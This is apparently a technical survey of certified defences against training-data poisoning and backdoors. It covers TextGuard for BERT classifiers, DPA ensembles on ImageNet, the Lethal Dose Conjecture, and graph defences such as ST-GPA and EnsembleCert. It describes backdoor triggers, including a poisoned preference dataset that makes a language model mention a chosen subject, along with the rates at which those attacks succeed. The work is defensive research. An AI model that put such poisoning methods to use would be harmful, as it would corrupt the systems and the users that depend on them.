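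Ghitu and Wicker use mixed-integer programming to compute a similar certificate for batches of 100 prompts, with language models trained on 20 groups of examples. For a model with about two billion parameters, their method certified the first output token against five changes for 54% of prompts, up from 45%.

### Better accuracy without a certificate

Pei and colleagues also built a version of TextGuard that gives up the guarantee for higher accuracy. The defender first trains an ordinary BERT model on the possibly poisoned data, then removes each word from each training text in turn and measures how much the model's internal features change. This takes about four million extra forward passes on AG's News. The defender flags a word as suspicious if it is among the five most influential words in at least 20 training texts, or ten for AG's News.

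Each suspect word goes to only one group, while all other words go to every group. The training texts keep their original word order. At prediction time, every classifier reads the whole text, including any trigger, so the certificate no longer applies.

| Dataset | k | This version | Undefended model | Accuracy after clean training | Undefended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9 | 344 s | 126 s | 89.29% | 91.76% |
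| HSOL | 7 | 316 s | 127 s | 92.39% | 95.41% |
| AG's News | 9 | 5,950 s | 2,178 s | 91.80% | 94.36% |

Training with TextGuard took 2.5 to 2.7 times as long as undefended training. On SST-2, five uncertified defences took a similar time, between 256 and 330 seconds. TextGuard's figures are wall-clock times with its classifiers trained in parallel, so its total training compute is probably a larger multiple of the undefended compute.

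Much of the gain comes from keeping the word order. When Pei and colleagues went back to splitting and sorting the words on HSOL, accuracy fell from about 91% to 81%, and the success rate of the inserted-sentence attack rose from 10% to 78%.

The TextGuard paper also compares the method's 89.29% on SST-2 with 80.72% for a classifier that uses only word counts, and concludes that TextGuard can understand phrases such as "not a bad journey at all". This conclusion applies only to the uncertified version, because each classifier in the certified version receives a sorted list of words, which contains exactly the same information as their counts.

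The uncertified version resisted several attacks well. On SST-2, an attack that inserted a single odd word such as "cf" into 10% of the training texts succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended model and 15.68% of the time against this version. The defence was much weaker when the trigger was a style of writing, which affects many words at once. That attack succeeded 67.87% of the time, compared with 77.41% without a defence.

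On HSOL, TextGuard correctly classified 87.28% of texts containing a three-word trigger in a clean-label attack designed to evade it, while its certified accuracy was 15.30%. Pei and colleagues present the certified accuracy as a lower bound on the accuracy under attack, but they measured the two on different versions of TextGuard, so the gap doesn't show how loose the bound is.

### Back to splitting examples

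Ghitu and Wicker cite TextGuard in their 2026 work on text generation, but they split the training data by example, into 20 to 500 groups. Sorting words into groups would be a poor fit for their task, since a model has to learn word order to write a sentence. They certify against changes to the training data and list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

They did test their ensembles against one such attack, which poisoned about 10% of a dataset of human preferences so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and an ensemble of 20 reduced this to 5.73%. As with TextGuard's uncertified version, this result is experimental, not guaranteed, because 20 groups of examples can certify against at most ten changes.

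## Smaller base classifiers: the ImageNet test of training and prediction time

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) objects that voting defences may need thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single classifier. Wang and Feizi questioned an assumption behind the amount of computation required: that every base classifier must be as large as a model trained on all the data. A network trained on a sixteenth of the images may not need to be that large.

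The ImageNet test used smaller networks as the base classifiers in Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which trains them on disjoint groups of examples. The training set had 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. It is about 21 times as large as MNIST's, and the classification task is much harder.

### Dividing the width by the square root of k

The width of a convolutional network is the number of filters in its layers. Each filter processes the output of every filter in the previous layer, so the computation in a layer is proportional to its own width multiplied by the width of the layer before. Halving both widths cuts the computation to a quarter. Wang and Feizi therefore use this rule:

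width of each base classifier = width of the single model / √k

With 16 groups, a layer of 128 filters shrinks to 32. The product of its input and output widths falls to one sixteenth, from 128 × 128 = 16,384 to 32 × 32 = 1,024, so sixteen narrow networks should need about as much computation per prediction as one wide network.

By the same rule, the saving should be even larger for training. The groups are disjoint, so each image passes through only one narrow network per epoch, and total training compute should fall to about 1/k of the single model's, apart from start-up.

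The rule does not hold for the first and last layers, because the number of input colour channels is fixed at three and the number of output classes at 1,000. Computation in these layers is proportional to the network's width, so 16 networks, each a quarter as wide, need four times as much there as one wide network. The output layer would be much smaller in a task with ten classes. Wang and Feizi offer the rule as a starting point that suits most architectures, since computation in transformers also grows with the square of the width, but they accept that a better rule may exist.

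### Training and prediction times

The single model was a ResNet-50, a common image network, at twice the standard width. Wang and Feizi trained every network for 20 epochs and measured all times on one RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card. The times per network are the totals divided by k.

| k | Width | Total training | Predicting 50,000 images, batches of 128 | Per network | Batches of 512 | Per network |
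|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 h | 14.8 s | 14.8 s | 13.6 s | 13.6 s |
| 3 | 74 | 3.7 h | 28.9 s | 9.6 s | 26.6 s | 8.9 s |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 h | 32.1 s | 8.0 s | 29.9 s | 7.5 s |
| 7 | 48 | 3.0 h | 47.2 s | 6.7 s | 44.7 s | 6.4 s |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 h | 58.9 s | 6.5 s | 56.0 s | 6.2 s |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 h | 119.4 s | 7.5 s | 77.9 s | 4.9 s |

All the ensembles took less time to train than the single model. But if training time had fallen in proportion to k, 16 groups would have taken about 20 minutes instead of 2.9 hours. Training time hardly changes beyond seven groups, which suggests that something other than the networks' arithmetic, perhaps loading the images, limited the speed.

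Prediction with 16 of the smaller networks took eight times as long as with the single model in batches of 128, and almost six times as long in batches of 512. Sixteen full-width networks would have been slower still, taking about 237 seconds in batches of 128 and 218 seconds in batches of 512.

Wang and Feizi attribute the lost speed to the parts of the network that don't shrink quadratically, such as the output layer. The output layer is probably too small to explain most of the loss. By a rough count, a standard ResNet-50 uses about 340 million multiplications for an image of this size, and 2 million of them are in the output layer. Even in the narrowest networks, the output layer's share would be only 1% or 2%.

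The effect of batch size points to a different cause, the time a GPU spends starting each layer regardless of how little work the layer contains. Larger batches spread this time over more images. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 cut the prediction time by 35% for the 16 narrowest networks, but by only 5% to 8% for the single model and the other ensembles. In batches of 128, a network of width 32 took longer than one of width 42, although it requires far less arithmetic. A system that answers one query at a time may gain even less from narrow networks.

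The choice of baseline also makes the training results look better. Wang and Feizi report that a standard-width ResNet-50 took 3.4 hours to train on all the data and reached a top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the top prediction is correct) of 50.72%. The double-width model took 5.3 hours and reached 52.53%. Compared with the standard network, three groups took slightly longer to train and 16 groups saved only half an hour.

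The four-group ensemble consists of four networks of this standard width, so its timings imply that one such network takes about 8 seconds to classify the 50,000 images. The 16-group ensemble takes about 15 times as long as that single network in batches of 128 and ten times as long in batches of 512.

After about 4 million predictions, the ensemble has used more total GPU time than even the double-width model. Sixteen groups save 2.4 hours of training but add 105 seconds for every 50,000 predictions in batches of 128.

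Sorting the examples into a fixed order, which DPA needs for repeatable training, also takes longer with a dataset of this size. Earlier versions compared images pixel by pixel. Wang and Feizi instead compute two randomly weighted sums of each image's pixel values and sort by those. The chance that any two different images share both sums is about 1 in 10^17. In the worst case, sorting the sums takes about one twentieth as much work as sorting the images.

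### The loss of accuracy

Top-100 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the model's 100 best guesses. Wang and Feizi calculate it for an ensemble by letting each network vote for 100 classes. The last column gives the largest number of inserted images that a vote on the top class could be certified against.

| k | Images per group | Top-1, one network | Top-1, vote | Top-100, one network | Top-100, vote | Highest possible radius |
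|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,000 | 52.53% | – | 97.03% | – | 0 |
| 3 | 427,000 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 90.92% | 92.70% | 1 |
| 4 | 320,000 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 85.71% | 91.95% | 2 |
| 7 | 183,000 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 81.20% | 88.72% | 3 |
| 9 | 142,000 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 77.33% | 86.85% | 4 |
| 16 | 80,000 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 72.27% | 83.17% | 8 |

With three groups, top-1 accuracy falls by 16.6 points, and the guarantee covers at most one inserted image out of 1.28 million. With 16 groups, it falls by 34.2 points, and the guarantee covers at most eight. Top-100 accuracy falls by only 4.3 and 13.9 points respectively, so an ensemble could still be useful for narrowing down the possible labels.

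With 1,000 classes to choose from, three networks often each choose a different class. DPA then breaks the tie by returning the class with the lowest number, which is arbitrary. This may be why voting adds only three points to top-1 accuracy with three groups but seven or eight with the larger ensembles.

Most of the accuracy loss comes from training on less data, not from using narrower networks. The standard-width ResNet-50 scored 50.72% when trained on all the images and 24.02% when trained on a quarter of them. Four of these networks, each trained on a quarter of the images, scored 32.06% by voting together.

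Longer training might recover some of this loss. Every network made 20 passes over its own group, so a network with a quarter of the data made only a quarter as many updates, if the batch size was the same. But extra epochs would use up the training time that the defence had saved.

The amount of data therefore limits k in this experiment well before computing time does. Even with 16 groups, training takes under three hours on one card and classifying an image in a batch takes about 2.4 milliseconds, but each network has only about 80 training images per class.

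### Protection against attacks larger than the certificate

Wang and Feizi also tested the ensembles against backdoor attacks that poisoned many more images than any of these certificates can cover. The attacker put a black square in randomly chosen training images and relabelled them as the target class. The figures show how often the trigger made the model choose that class.

| Trigger size | Poisoned images | Single model | k = 3 | k = 16 |
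|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 54.20% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.27% | 97.56% | 97.25% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 15.45% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 75.04% | 2.13% |

Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned images in each group, but not their average percentage. With 1,281 poisoned images and 16 groups, each network trains on about 80 of them, too few to learn to associate a single black pixel with the target class. A large square is easier to learn, and 24 poisoned images per group were enough.

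The attack becomes less successful when the training set shrinks, even though the percentage of poison stays the same, which Wang and Feizi call "poisoning overfitting". An attack without this weakness would succeed against the ensemble as often as against a single model, so the results apply only to the attacks tested.

### Estimating the largest useful k

To choose k by trial and error, a defender would have to train a whole ensemble for each candidate value. Wang and Feizi propose a shortcut based on a single network:

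largest useful k ≈ N / n

The data-to-complexity ratio is N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of examples one network needs to reach an acceptable accuracy. The defender finds n by training one network on half of the data, then one on a quarter, and so on until the accuracy is too low. Training one base classifier for each of the five values of k in the ImageNet study would take about 3 hours in total, while training all five ensembles took 15.8 hours.

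Suppose a defender needs a top-1 accuracy of 30% on ImageNet. A network trained on 427,000 images reaches 32.88%, and one trained on 320,000 reaches 24.02%, so n, the number of images one network needs to reach 30%, is between these sizes. The full training set is between three and four times n, which allows three groups. Four groups would also meet the requirement, because their vote reaches 32.06%.

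The estimate is conservative because it leaves out the improvement from voting. A single network reaches a top-100 accuracy of 85% when trained on a quarter of the data, but not on a seventh. The table therefore gives an estimate of four to six groups, but a vote of nine groups still reaches 86.85%.

Wang and Feizi's argument that voting adds little when the ensemble's accuracy is high does not hold for every dataset. In Levine and Feizi's MNIST experiments, a network trained on 50 digits was 77% accurate. If the required accuracy were 90%, n would have to be more than 50, and the ratio would give fewer than 1,200 groups. Yet an ensemble of 3,000 networks was 93% accurate, with each network right only half the time. The ratio is a useful starting point, but a defender who relied on it alone could end up with a much weaker guarantee than the data allow.

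### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The same ratio may limit how much poisoning any defence can withstand, whether or not it uses voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* defines n as the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method can reliably classify a given test input. It conjectures that with a training set of N examples, an attacker who inserts or removes an average of about N/n examples can reduce any method's chance of classifying that input correctly to that of random guessing.

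The intuition is that a learner needs n good examples to learn the task. If N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so a sample of the size the learner needs isn't reliably clean.

With the best possible learning method, DPA would come within a constant factor of this limit. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and the method needs 1,000 of them, so the defender makes 50 groups. If 60% of the classifiers vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the lead is 20 votes and the certified radius is about ten. The conjecture sets the limit at some constant multiple of N/n = 50. Doubling the dataset would double both the radius and the limit, so their ratio would stay the same.

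The paper proves the conjecture for three simplified tasks:

- A perfect feature extractor has already sorted the inputs into clusters, one for each class, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. With c classes, it needs about c examples, and poisoning about 1/c of the data defeats any defence.
- The labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise them. With m possible inputs, it needs about m examples, and the attacker has to poison about 1/m of the data.
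- The examples of each class form a round, bell-shaped cloud. The learner needs more examples when a test input is almost equally close to two clouds, and the share the attacker has to poison falls in the same proportion.

The proofs exclude learners that ignore the training labels, such as one that always gives the same answer.

The paper also makes a more general argument about two possible data sources that require different answers but differ in only a small share δ of their examples. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the sources apart, and an attacker who changes a share δ of the dataset can make one look exactly like the other. This explains why the number of examples a learner needs should be inversely related to the share of poisoned examples it can tolerate, but it does not prove the conjecture for photographs or text.

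The conjecture can't give a maximum number of poisoned images for ImageNet, because it leaves a constant unspecified and nobody knows the n of the best possible learner for real tasks. A defender can measure n for a ResNet, but a better learning method might need fewer examples, which would raise the limit.

Proofs in learning theory suggest the same for tasks with two classes. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the test input and can replace a share η of the training examples. If some rule in the set that the learner chooses from makes no mistakes, the lowest error rate the learner can guarantee is proportional to d × η. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

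Without poisoning, a learner needs about n = d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. Under attack, it can keep its error near ε as long as the attacker controls no more than about 1/n of the data, which is again N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. For example, if d = 10 and the acceptable error rate is 5%, n is about 200, and the learner could withstand about 250 replacements in a dataset of 50,000, ignoring constant factors.

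*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extended this to tasks where even the best rule makes mistakes. Poisoning then adds an extra error of about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning from only n clean examples adds an extra error of about √(d/n), so poisoning a share 1/n of the data does about as much harm as having only n examples.

The learner that achieves this result chooses its rule partly at random. Hanneke and colleagues showed that on some simple tasks of this kind, an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least twice as many mistakes as the best rule. DPA is deterministic, so these theorems don't guarantee that it is close to the best possible defence when the labels are noisy.

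### Learning from fewer examples

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tested how far a method that learns from less data can strengthen the guarantee. It trained DPA's networks with AutoAugment, a set of automatic changes to the training images such as rotations and colour shifts. These networks matched the accuracy of the original ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on the GTSRB traffic signs.

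The defender could therefore use more groups without making the base classifiers less accurate. At similar certified accuracy, DPA could withstand roughly twice as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs.

The paper attributes the gain in data efficiency to the augmentation, but some of it may have come from the new networks' longer training. On CIFAR-10, the number of epochs rose from 200 to 600 and the batch size fell from 128 to 16, so the new networks received about 24 times as many updates for the same amount of data. On the traffic signs, the number of epochs rose to 1,000.

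Another experiment in the paper used a base classifier that needs hardly any training. The classifier describes each image by the directions of its edges and takes a vote among the most similar training images, or abstains if none are similar enough. With this classifier, DPA was about as robust as a nearest-neighbour defence that had previously seemed much stronger, though only where low accuracy was acceptable.

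Pretrained models can reduce n much further, because they have already learned most of what the task requires. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiment on choosing software tools, 100 examples per language model were enough to bring the median guarantee almost to its ceiling. The number of votes therefore limited the guarantee, and smaller groups might have raised it. The paper compares the ensemble's accuracy with that of the model before fine-tuning, not with a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

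Pretraining does not always make the base models agree. Ghitu and Wicker also trained language models on human preferences with 20 groups, where the highest possible radius is ten. With an ordinary vote, they certified the first token of the answer against nine changes for 46% of prompts with OLMo-1B, but only 10% with the larger Gemma2-2B. Run-Off Election, which adds a second round of voting, raised these figures to 62% and 42%.

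Lai and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers can need even fewer examples. Their method uses CLIP's features of both the images and the class names, without an ensemble. With ten images for each of five classes, it was 98% accurate on a collection of small photographs, compared with 88% for an earlier certified method that did not use the names. On a harder collection, it certified 92% of test images against three poisoned examples, compared with 70% for the earlier method.

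## Graph data: extra work in each group when labels and links are scarce

Pretraining lets base classifiers learn from small groups, but on graph data a group can be too small to contain an example of every class. In node classification, the data form a single graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and the task is to predict the subjects of unlabelled papers from the labelled ones. A graph neural network (GNN) does this by combining each node's features, such as the words in a paper, with those of the nodes linked to it.

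The links carry much of the information. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained two-layer neural networks on Cora, a set of papers in seven subjects linked by citations, using 20 labelled papers per subject. A GNN was 80% accurate, while a network that ignored the links was 56% accurate.

Gosch and colleagues use voting to defend graph neural networks (GNNs) against an attacker who can flip labels, add or remove links, or both, but cannot alter node features. Their method, Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA), adds predicted labels and links to each group before training the final classifier, so it trains several networks per group instead of one.

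### What splitting removes

Cora-ML, another citation network, has 2,810 papers, 7,981 links and seven subjects. To defend against label flips, the defender assigns each label to a group by hashing the paper's features. Every base classifier receives the whole graph but only the labels in its own group. If 40% of the papers have labels and the defender splits them into 281 groups, each group has four labels on average, which is too few to cover all seven subjects.

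In the experiments, 843 of the papers (30%) had labels. With 80 groups, each base classifier had about ten labels, half for training and half for choosing the best training epoch. The vote was close to 40% accurate, compared with 78.77% for a single GNN with all the labels. With 100 groups, accuracy fell to just over 20%.

To defend against link poisoning, the defender divides the links instead and gives every classifier all the labels. With 50 groups, each group has about 160 links, so at least 2,490 of the 2,810 papers have no links in that group. The GNN then works much like a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses only each paper's own features. An MLP is 74% accurate on Cora-ML, and link poisoning cannot affect it. Beyond about 30 groups, the ensemble of GNNs is less accurate than a single MLP, so its guarantee offers no advantage.

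Li, Han and Wu give a rough formula for the number of labels a GNN needs to spread information across a graph:

labels needed ≈ number of nodes / (average links per node)^(number of layers)

A paper in Cora-ML has 5.7 links on average, so a two-layer GNN needs about 87 labels. By the data-to-complexity ratio, 843 labels would then be enough for about ten groups.

### Filling in the labels

ST-GPA gets well past ten groups by predicting the labels that each group lacks. For every group, the defender:

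1. spreads the group's labels along the links of the graph, a method called label propagation, and adds the 50 highest-scoring papers for each subject to the training set;
2. trains a GNN on the enlarged set and adds its 50 most confident predictions for each subject;
3. trains the final GNN, which votes.

Label propagation gives each paper a score for every subject and updates the scores up to 100 times:

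new scores = 0.9 × weighted sum of the linked papers' scores + 0.1 × known label

On Cora-ML, ten real labels can grow to about 360 after the first step and about 710 after the second.

Many of these labels may be wrong, and propagation can spread the error from a single flipped label across a whole region of the graph. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because each group's predictions depend only on its own labels and on features and links that the attacker can't change in this setting. One flip therefore still affects only one vote, which the certificate already counts as lost.

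Li, Han and Wu had introduced both ways of adding labels for single GNNs. They call the first co-training and the second self-training. For co-training, they used a random-walk method called ParWalks instead of label propagation. Their results show why the extra work matters for small groups:

| Dataset | Labels | GNN alone | ParWalks alone | GNN after co-training | GNN after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
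| PubMed | about 6 | 46.4% | 61.4% | 62.2% | 51.9% |
| Cora | about 14 | 42.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 53.7% |
| CiteSeer | about 17 | 33.4% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Cora | about 135 | 79.3% | 70.2% | 80.8% | 80.0% |

The random walk is more accurate than the GNN with two or three labels per subject, because it has no network to train. With about 19, the GNN is more accurate and the added labels make little difference. This fits Gosch and colleagues' finding that ST-GPA works best when label propagation comes first, since a GNN trained on ten labels makes poor predictions.

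With the added labels, the ensembles were generally between 70% and 80% accurate. On Cora-ML, they used 80 groups, which can certify at most 40 flips. Gosch and colleagues consider more than 100 groups impractical on that dataset because some would receive no labels. Levine and Feizi make equal groups by sorting the examples and assigning them in turn, which should avoid empty groups, but each group would still have only about eight labels.

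The ensemble also came close to an exact certificate for a single, infinitely wide GNN. The exact method handles only 20 to 40 labels in two classes, so Gosch and colleagues compared the two on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5% of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 66.5% for the ensemble and 68.7% for the exact method, though the ensemble's figure is uncertain because it varied by about 18 points between runs. With 10% flipped, the ensemble certified 36.2% and the exact method 32.6%.

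### Label propagation and ParWalks

Gosch and colleagues replaced ParWalks with label propagation to save time. ParWalks comes from *Learning with Partially Absorbing Random Walks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2012). It uses random walks that follow links and have some chance of stopping at each node. A paper probably belongs to a subject if walks that start from it often stop at labelled papers on that subject.

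Calculating these probabilities for every pair of nodes means inverting a matrix with one row and one column per node. For a related method, *Transduction on Directed Graphs via Absorbing Random Walks* (2014) gives a computing time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, or less if the graph has few links. The largest graph in the experiments, ogbn-arxiv, has 169,343 papers, so the full inverse would have about 29 billion entries. For label propagation, *Graph-based semi-supervised learning for relational networks* (2016) gives a time per update proportional to the number of classes times the total number of nodes and links. On PubMed, which has 19,717 papers, 100 updates take roughly 33 million basic operations.

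The two methods gave almost the same accuracy on Cora-ML, without poisoning and at each certified number of flips. Results on the other datasets were similar except on CiteSeer, where certified accuracy was about 10% lower with label propagation. Gosch and colleagues consider this loss acceptable given the "vastly shorter training time", but they give no times for ParWalks.

The saving may be small on graphs of this size. Li, Han and Wu report that ParWalks took less than 0.38 seconds on PubMed, because they solved a sparse system of equations. Gosch and colleagues spent a total of 2.7 seconds on each PubMed group. The ParWalks matrix depends only on the links, which are the same for every group in a defence against label flips, so a defender could do the slow part of the calculation once and reuse the result for all k groups. On CiteSeer, that might be worth doing for the higher certified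 accuracy.

### Filling in the links

When the attacker can poison links, the defender trains a GNN for each group on that group's few links and all the labels. The defender then adds links between pairs of papers that this GNN confidently assigns to the same subject, and trains a second GNN on the result. Each group can gain up to 20 times as many links as the original graph has, or about 160,000 on Cora-ML.

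Gosch and colleagues avoid scoring every possible pair, about 4 million in each Cora-ML group, by sorting the papers in each subject by confidence. The best pair is then the top two papers, the next best is the first and third, and the algorithm keeps a short list of candidates for the pair after that. Its running time is almost proportional to the number of links added.

This works even when a group has hardly any real links. With 800 groups, each Cora-ML group has about ten links, so the network relies almost entirely on labels and features, which the attacker cannot change here. Adding more groups therefore does little further harm, and Gosch and colleagues see no theoretical limit on k for this type of attack. 800 groups can certify at most 400 link changes, or 5% of the links in Cora-ML.

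But the gain over an MLP is modest. In a comparison of three types of GNN, the ensembles were about 76% accurate without poisoning, while an MLP scores 74% on Cora-ML and 73% on PubMed. The ensemble needs at least 1,600 training runs, compared with one for an MLP. The MLP's guarantee against link poisoning also holds for any number of link changes, whereas the ensemble stops being useful once there are enough changes for its certified accuracy to fall below the MLP's. On CiteSeer, the MLP was more accurate than even an undefended standard GNN (70.35% compared with 67.46%).

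Filling in both labels and links also assumes that most links join nodes of the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, ST-GPA began to help when 60% of links did so and gave strong results above 70%. In Cora, the figure is 81%.

### Running times

In DPA, the groups add up to one dataset, so most of the extra training time comes from start-up. In ST-GPA, every base classifier processes all the nodes, and in the defence against label flips it also processes all the links. The cost is therefore:

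total training compute ≈ k × training runs per group × compute to train one GNN on the graph

Gosch and colleagues measured the time per group on a GTX 1080 Ti, an older consumer graphics card, and ran the search for new links on one processor core. The totals below are these times multiplied by 80 groups for labels and 800 for links, the paper's defaults.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Seconds per group, labels | Total, 80 groups | Seconds per group, links | Total, 800 groups |
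|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 5.5 | 7 min | 1.0 | 13 min |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,069 | 5.5 | 7 min | 2.0 | 27 min |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 6.4 | 9 min | 1.9 | 25 min |
| Wiki-CS | 11,701 | 216,123 | 3.1 | 4 min | 19.3 | 4.3 h |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 2.7 | 4 min | 9.3 | 2.1 h |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40.9 | 55 min | 67.8 | 15 h |

When labels were scarce, training on a group's original labels, co-training and self-training each took about a third of the group's training time. On Cora-ML, these stages took 2.3, 1.7 and 2.4 seconds per group. If training one undefended GNN also takes about 2.3 seconds, training the 80-group ensemble takes roughly 220 times as long. The published algorithm doesn't use the training run on the original labels, so that run seems to serve only as a baseline. Leaving it out would reduce the multiple to about 140.

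Gosch and colleagues say that the total time for labels rises roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. That doesn't hold for every dataset, since PubMed has seven times as many nodes as Cora-ML but took less than half as long per group.

Filling in links adds much more time on large graphs. It multiplied the time per group by about 1.7 on CiteSeer and 15 on ogbn-arxiv, compared with training only on the group's own links. These figures assume it adds as many links as the original graph contains, but the defence often adds several times more. Gosch and colleagues conclude that this defence does not scale to graphs the size of ogbn-arxiv, though their defence against label flips does.

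At prediction time, one pass through a GNN classifies every node in the graph, so 80 passes are enough to count the votes and calculate the certificates for all 2,810 papers in Cora-ML.

### Ensembles without filled-in groups

A defender can avoid the extra training runs by using fewer groups. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, a method that divides the links into 50 groups for node classification and trains one GNN per group. Training and certification can each take up to 50 times as long as for an ordinary GNN, and the largest possible radius is 25 changes. One version puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same group, so a node added by the attacker affects only one classifier, however many links it has.

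Gosch and colleagues tested PGNNCert on node classification with 60 groups, which required training 60 GNNs. They found that its certified accuracy against link changes was lower than that of a single MLP, a simpler network, on every dataset.

Random sampling takes far more training. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) defends against added nodes by randomly deleting nodes and links. Like RAB, it trains a separate model on each random version of the data, so it uses only 1,000 random graphs against poisoning, compared with 100,000 against attacks on the test graph alone. On Cora-ML, the method certified 55.4% of test papers against ten added nodes with up to five links each. Li, Pang and colleagues report higher certified accuracy against added nodes with PGNNCert, which uses 50 networks.

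### When both labels and links may be poisoned

ST-GPA uses the full set of links to fill in missing labels, and the full set of labels to fill in missing links. If the attacker can poison both, the defender has to divide both among the groups, so neither full set is available to fill in the other. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, each classifier would have about ten labels and 100 links. Label propagation could reach very few papers through so few links, and a GNN trained on ten labels would be unreliable at choosing which papers to connect.

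On the smaller datasets, Gosch and colleagues therefore had to keep k at around 10, which gives each Cora-ML group about 84 labels and 800 links. Ten votes can certify a prediction against at most five label flips and link changes combined, compared with 40 flips or 400 link changes when only one type of attack is possible. The ensembles certified almost no predictions against even one change, although filling in the groups raised accuracy on unpoisoned data by 15 to 20 percentage points.

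Computation isn't the obstacle here. The combined method adds links, propagates labels, adds a GNN's predictions, and then trains the classifier that votes. This takes at least three training runs per group, or 30 for ten groups. Repeating the cycle adds at least two more runs per group, but improved results only slightly on PubMed.

PubMed can be split into 200 to 250 groups because it has 5,915 training labels and only three classes. With 250 groups, each has about eight labels per class, whereas 80 groups on Cora-ML would leave each with between one and two. With 200 to 250 groups, the largest possible radius on PubMed is 100 to 125 changes, and the defence needs at least 600 to 750 training runs.

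## EnsembleCert: ten groups in place of a thousand

A black-box certificate assumes that a single label flip can change any base classifier's prediction. This is very pessimistic for large groups, since one wrong label will rarely change the prediction of a classifier trained on 5,000. EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, therefore calculates how many label flips each base classifier can withstand and uses these numbers to certify the ensemble. It applies to SS-DPA, the label-flip version of Deep Partition Aggregation with shared features.

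### The cheapest way to change the vote

Suppose five classifiers vote 4–1 for cat over dog. If one flipped label can switch one vote, two flips give dog a 3–2 win, so the black-box radius is one. Now suppose that switching any of the four cat votes to dog takes six flipped labels in that classifier's group. The attacker still has to switch two votes, which takes 12 flips, so the certified radius is 11.

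In practice, some classifiers are easier to change than others, and a classifier may be easier to change to one class than to another. Here is a vote among three classes, with the number of flips needed to make each classifier choose dog or horse. Cat wins all ties, and dog wins ties with horse.

| Classifier | Vote | Flips to reach dog | Flips to reach horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 10 | 3 |
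| 2 | cat | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | cat | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | dog | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | horse | 6 | 0 |

The black-box radius of this 3–1–1 vote is one. To put dog ahead of cat, an attacker could turn classifiers 2 and 5 to dog, which takes 13 flips. Turning classifier 2 to dog and classifier 1 to horse takes only ten. Dog and horse then have two votes each and cat has one, so dog wins. No successful attack takes fewer flips, so the certified radius is nine.

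Ten classifiers can vote for ten classes in 10^10 ways, and a thousand classifiers in 10^1,000 ways, so trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate only how many flips each rival class needs to overtake the current winner, even if a third class ends up ahead of both. A third class in the lead would also change the prediction, so the smallest number across all rivals is still the right one.

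For each rival, the defender then has to solve a multiple-choice knapsack problem, a standard type of puzzle that involves picking one option from each of several sets. Each classifier offers at most three useful options: leave its vote alone, turn it to the rival, or turn a vote for the winner to whichever class takes the fewest flips. A program goes through the classifiers one by one and records the fewest flips that achieve each possible reduction in the winner's lead. The work for one test input is therefore proportional to:

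number of classes × k²

With ten classes, this comes to 1,000 units of work for ten groups and 10 million for 1,000 groups.

If one flip is enough to change any classifier's prediction, the calculation gives the ordinary black-box radius. EnsembleCert therefore never gives a smaller guarantee than the black-box certificate for the same ensemble.

### Treating very wide networks as kernel methods

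EnsembleCert needs the number of label flips it would take to make each classifier predict each class. This is hard to calculate for an ordinary neural network, because a changed label affects every later step of training. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate these numbers with a second method, ScaLabelCert. It builds on LabelCert, which Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

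Both methods rely on neural networks becoming mathematically simpler as their layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, the effect of training depends only on the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how strongly training on one input changes the network's output for another. The infinitely wide network is equivalent to kernel regression when trained with a squared-error loss, and to a support vector machine (SVM) when trained with a soft-margin loss, which penalises examples on the wrong side of the class boundary or too close to it.

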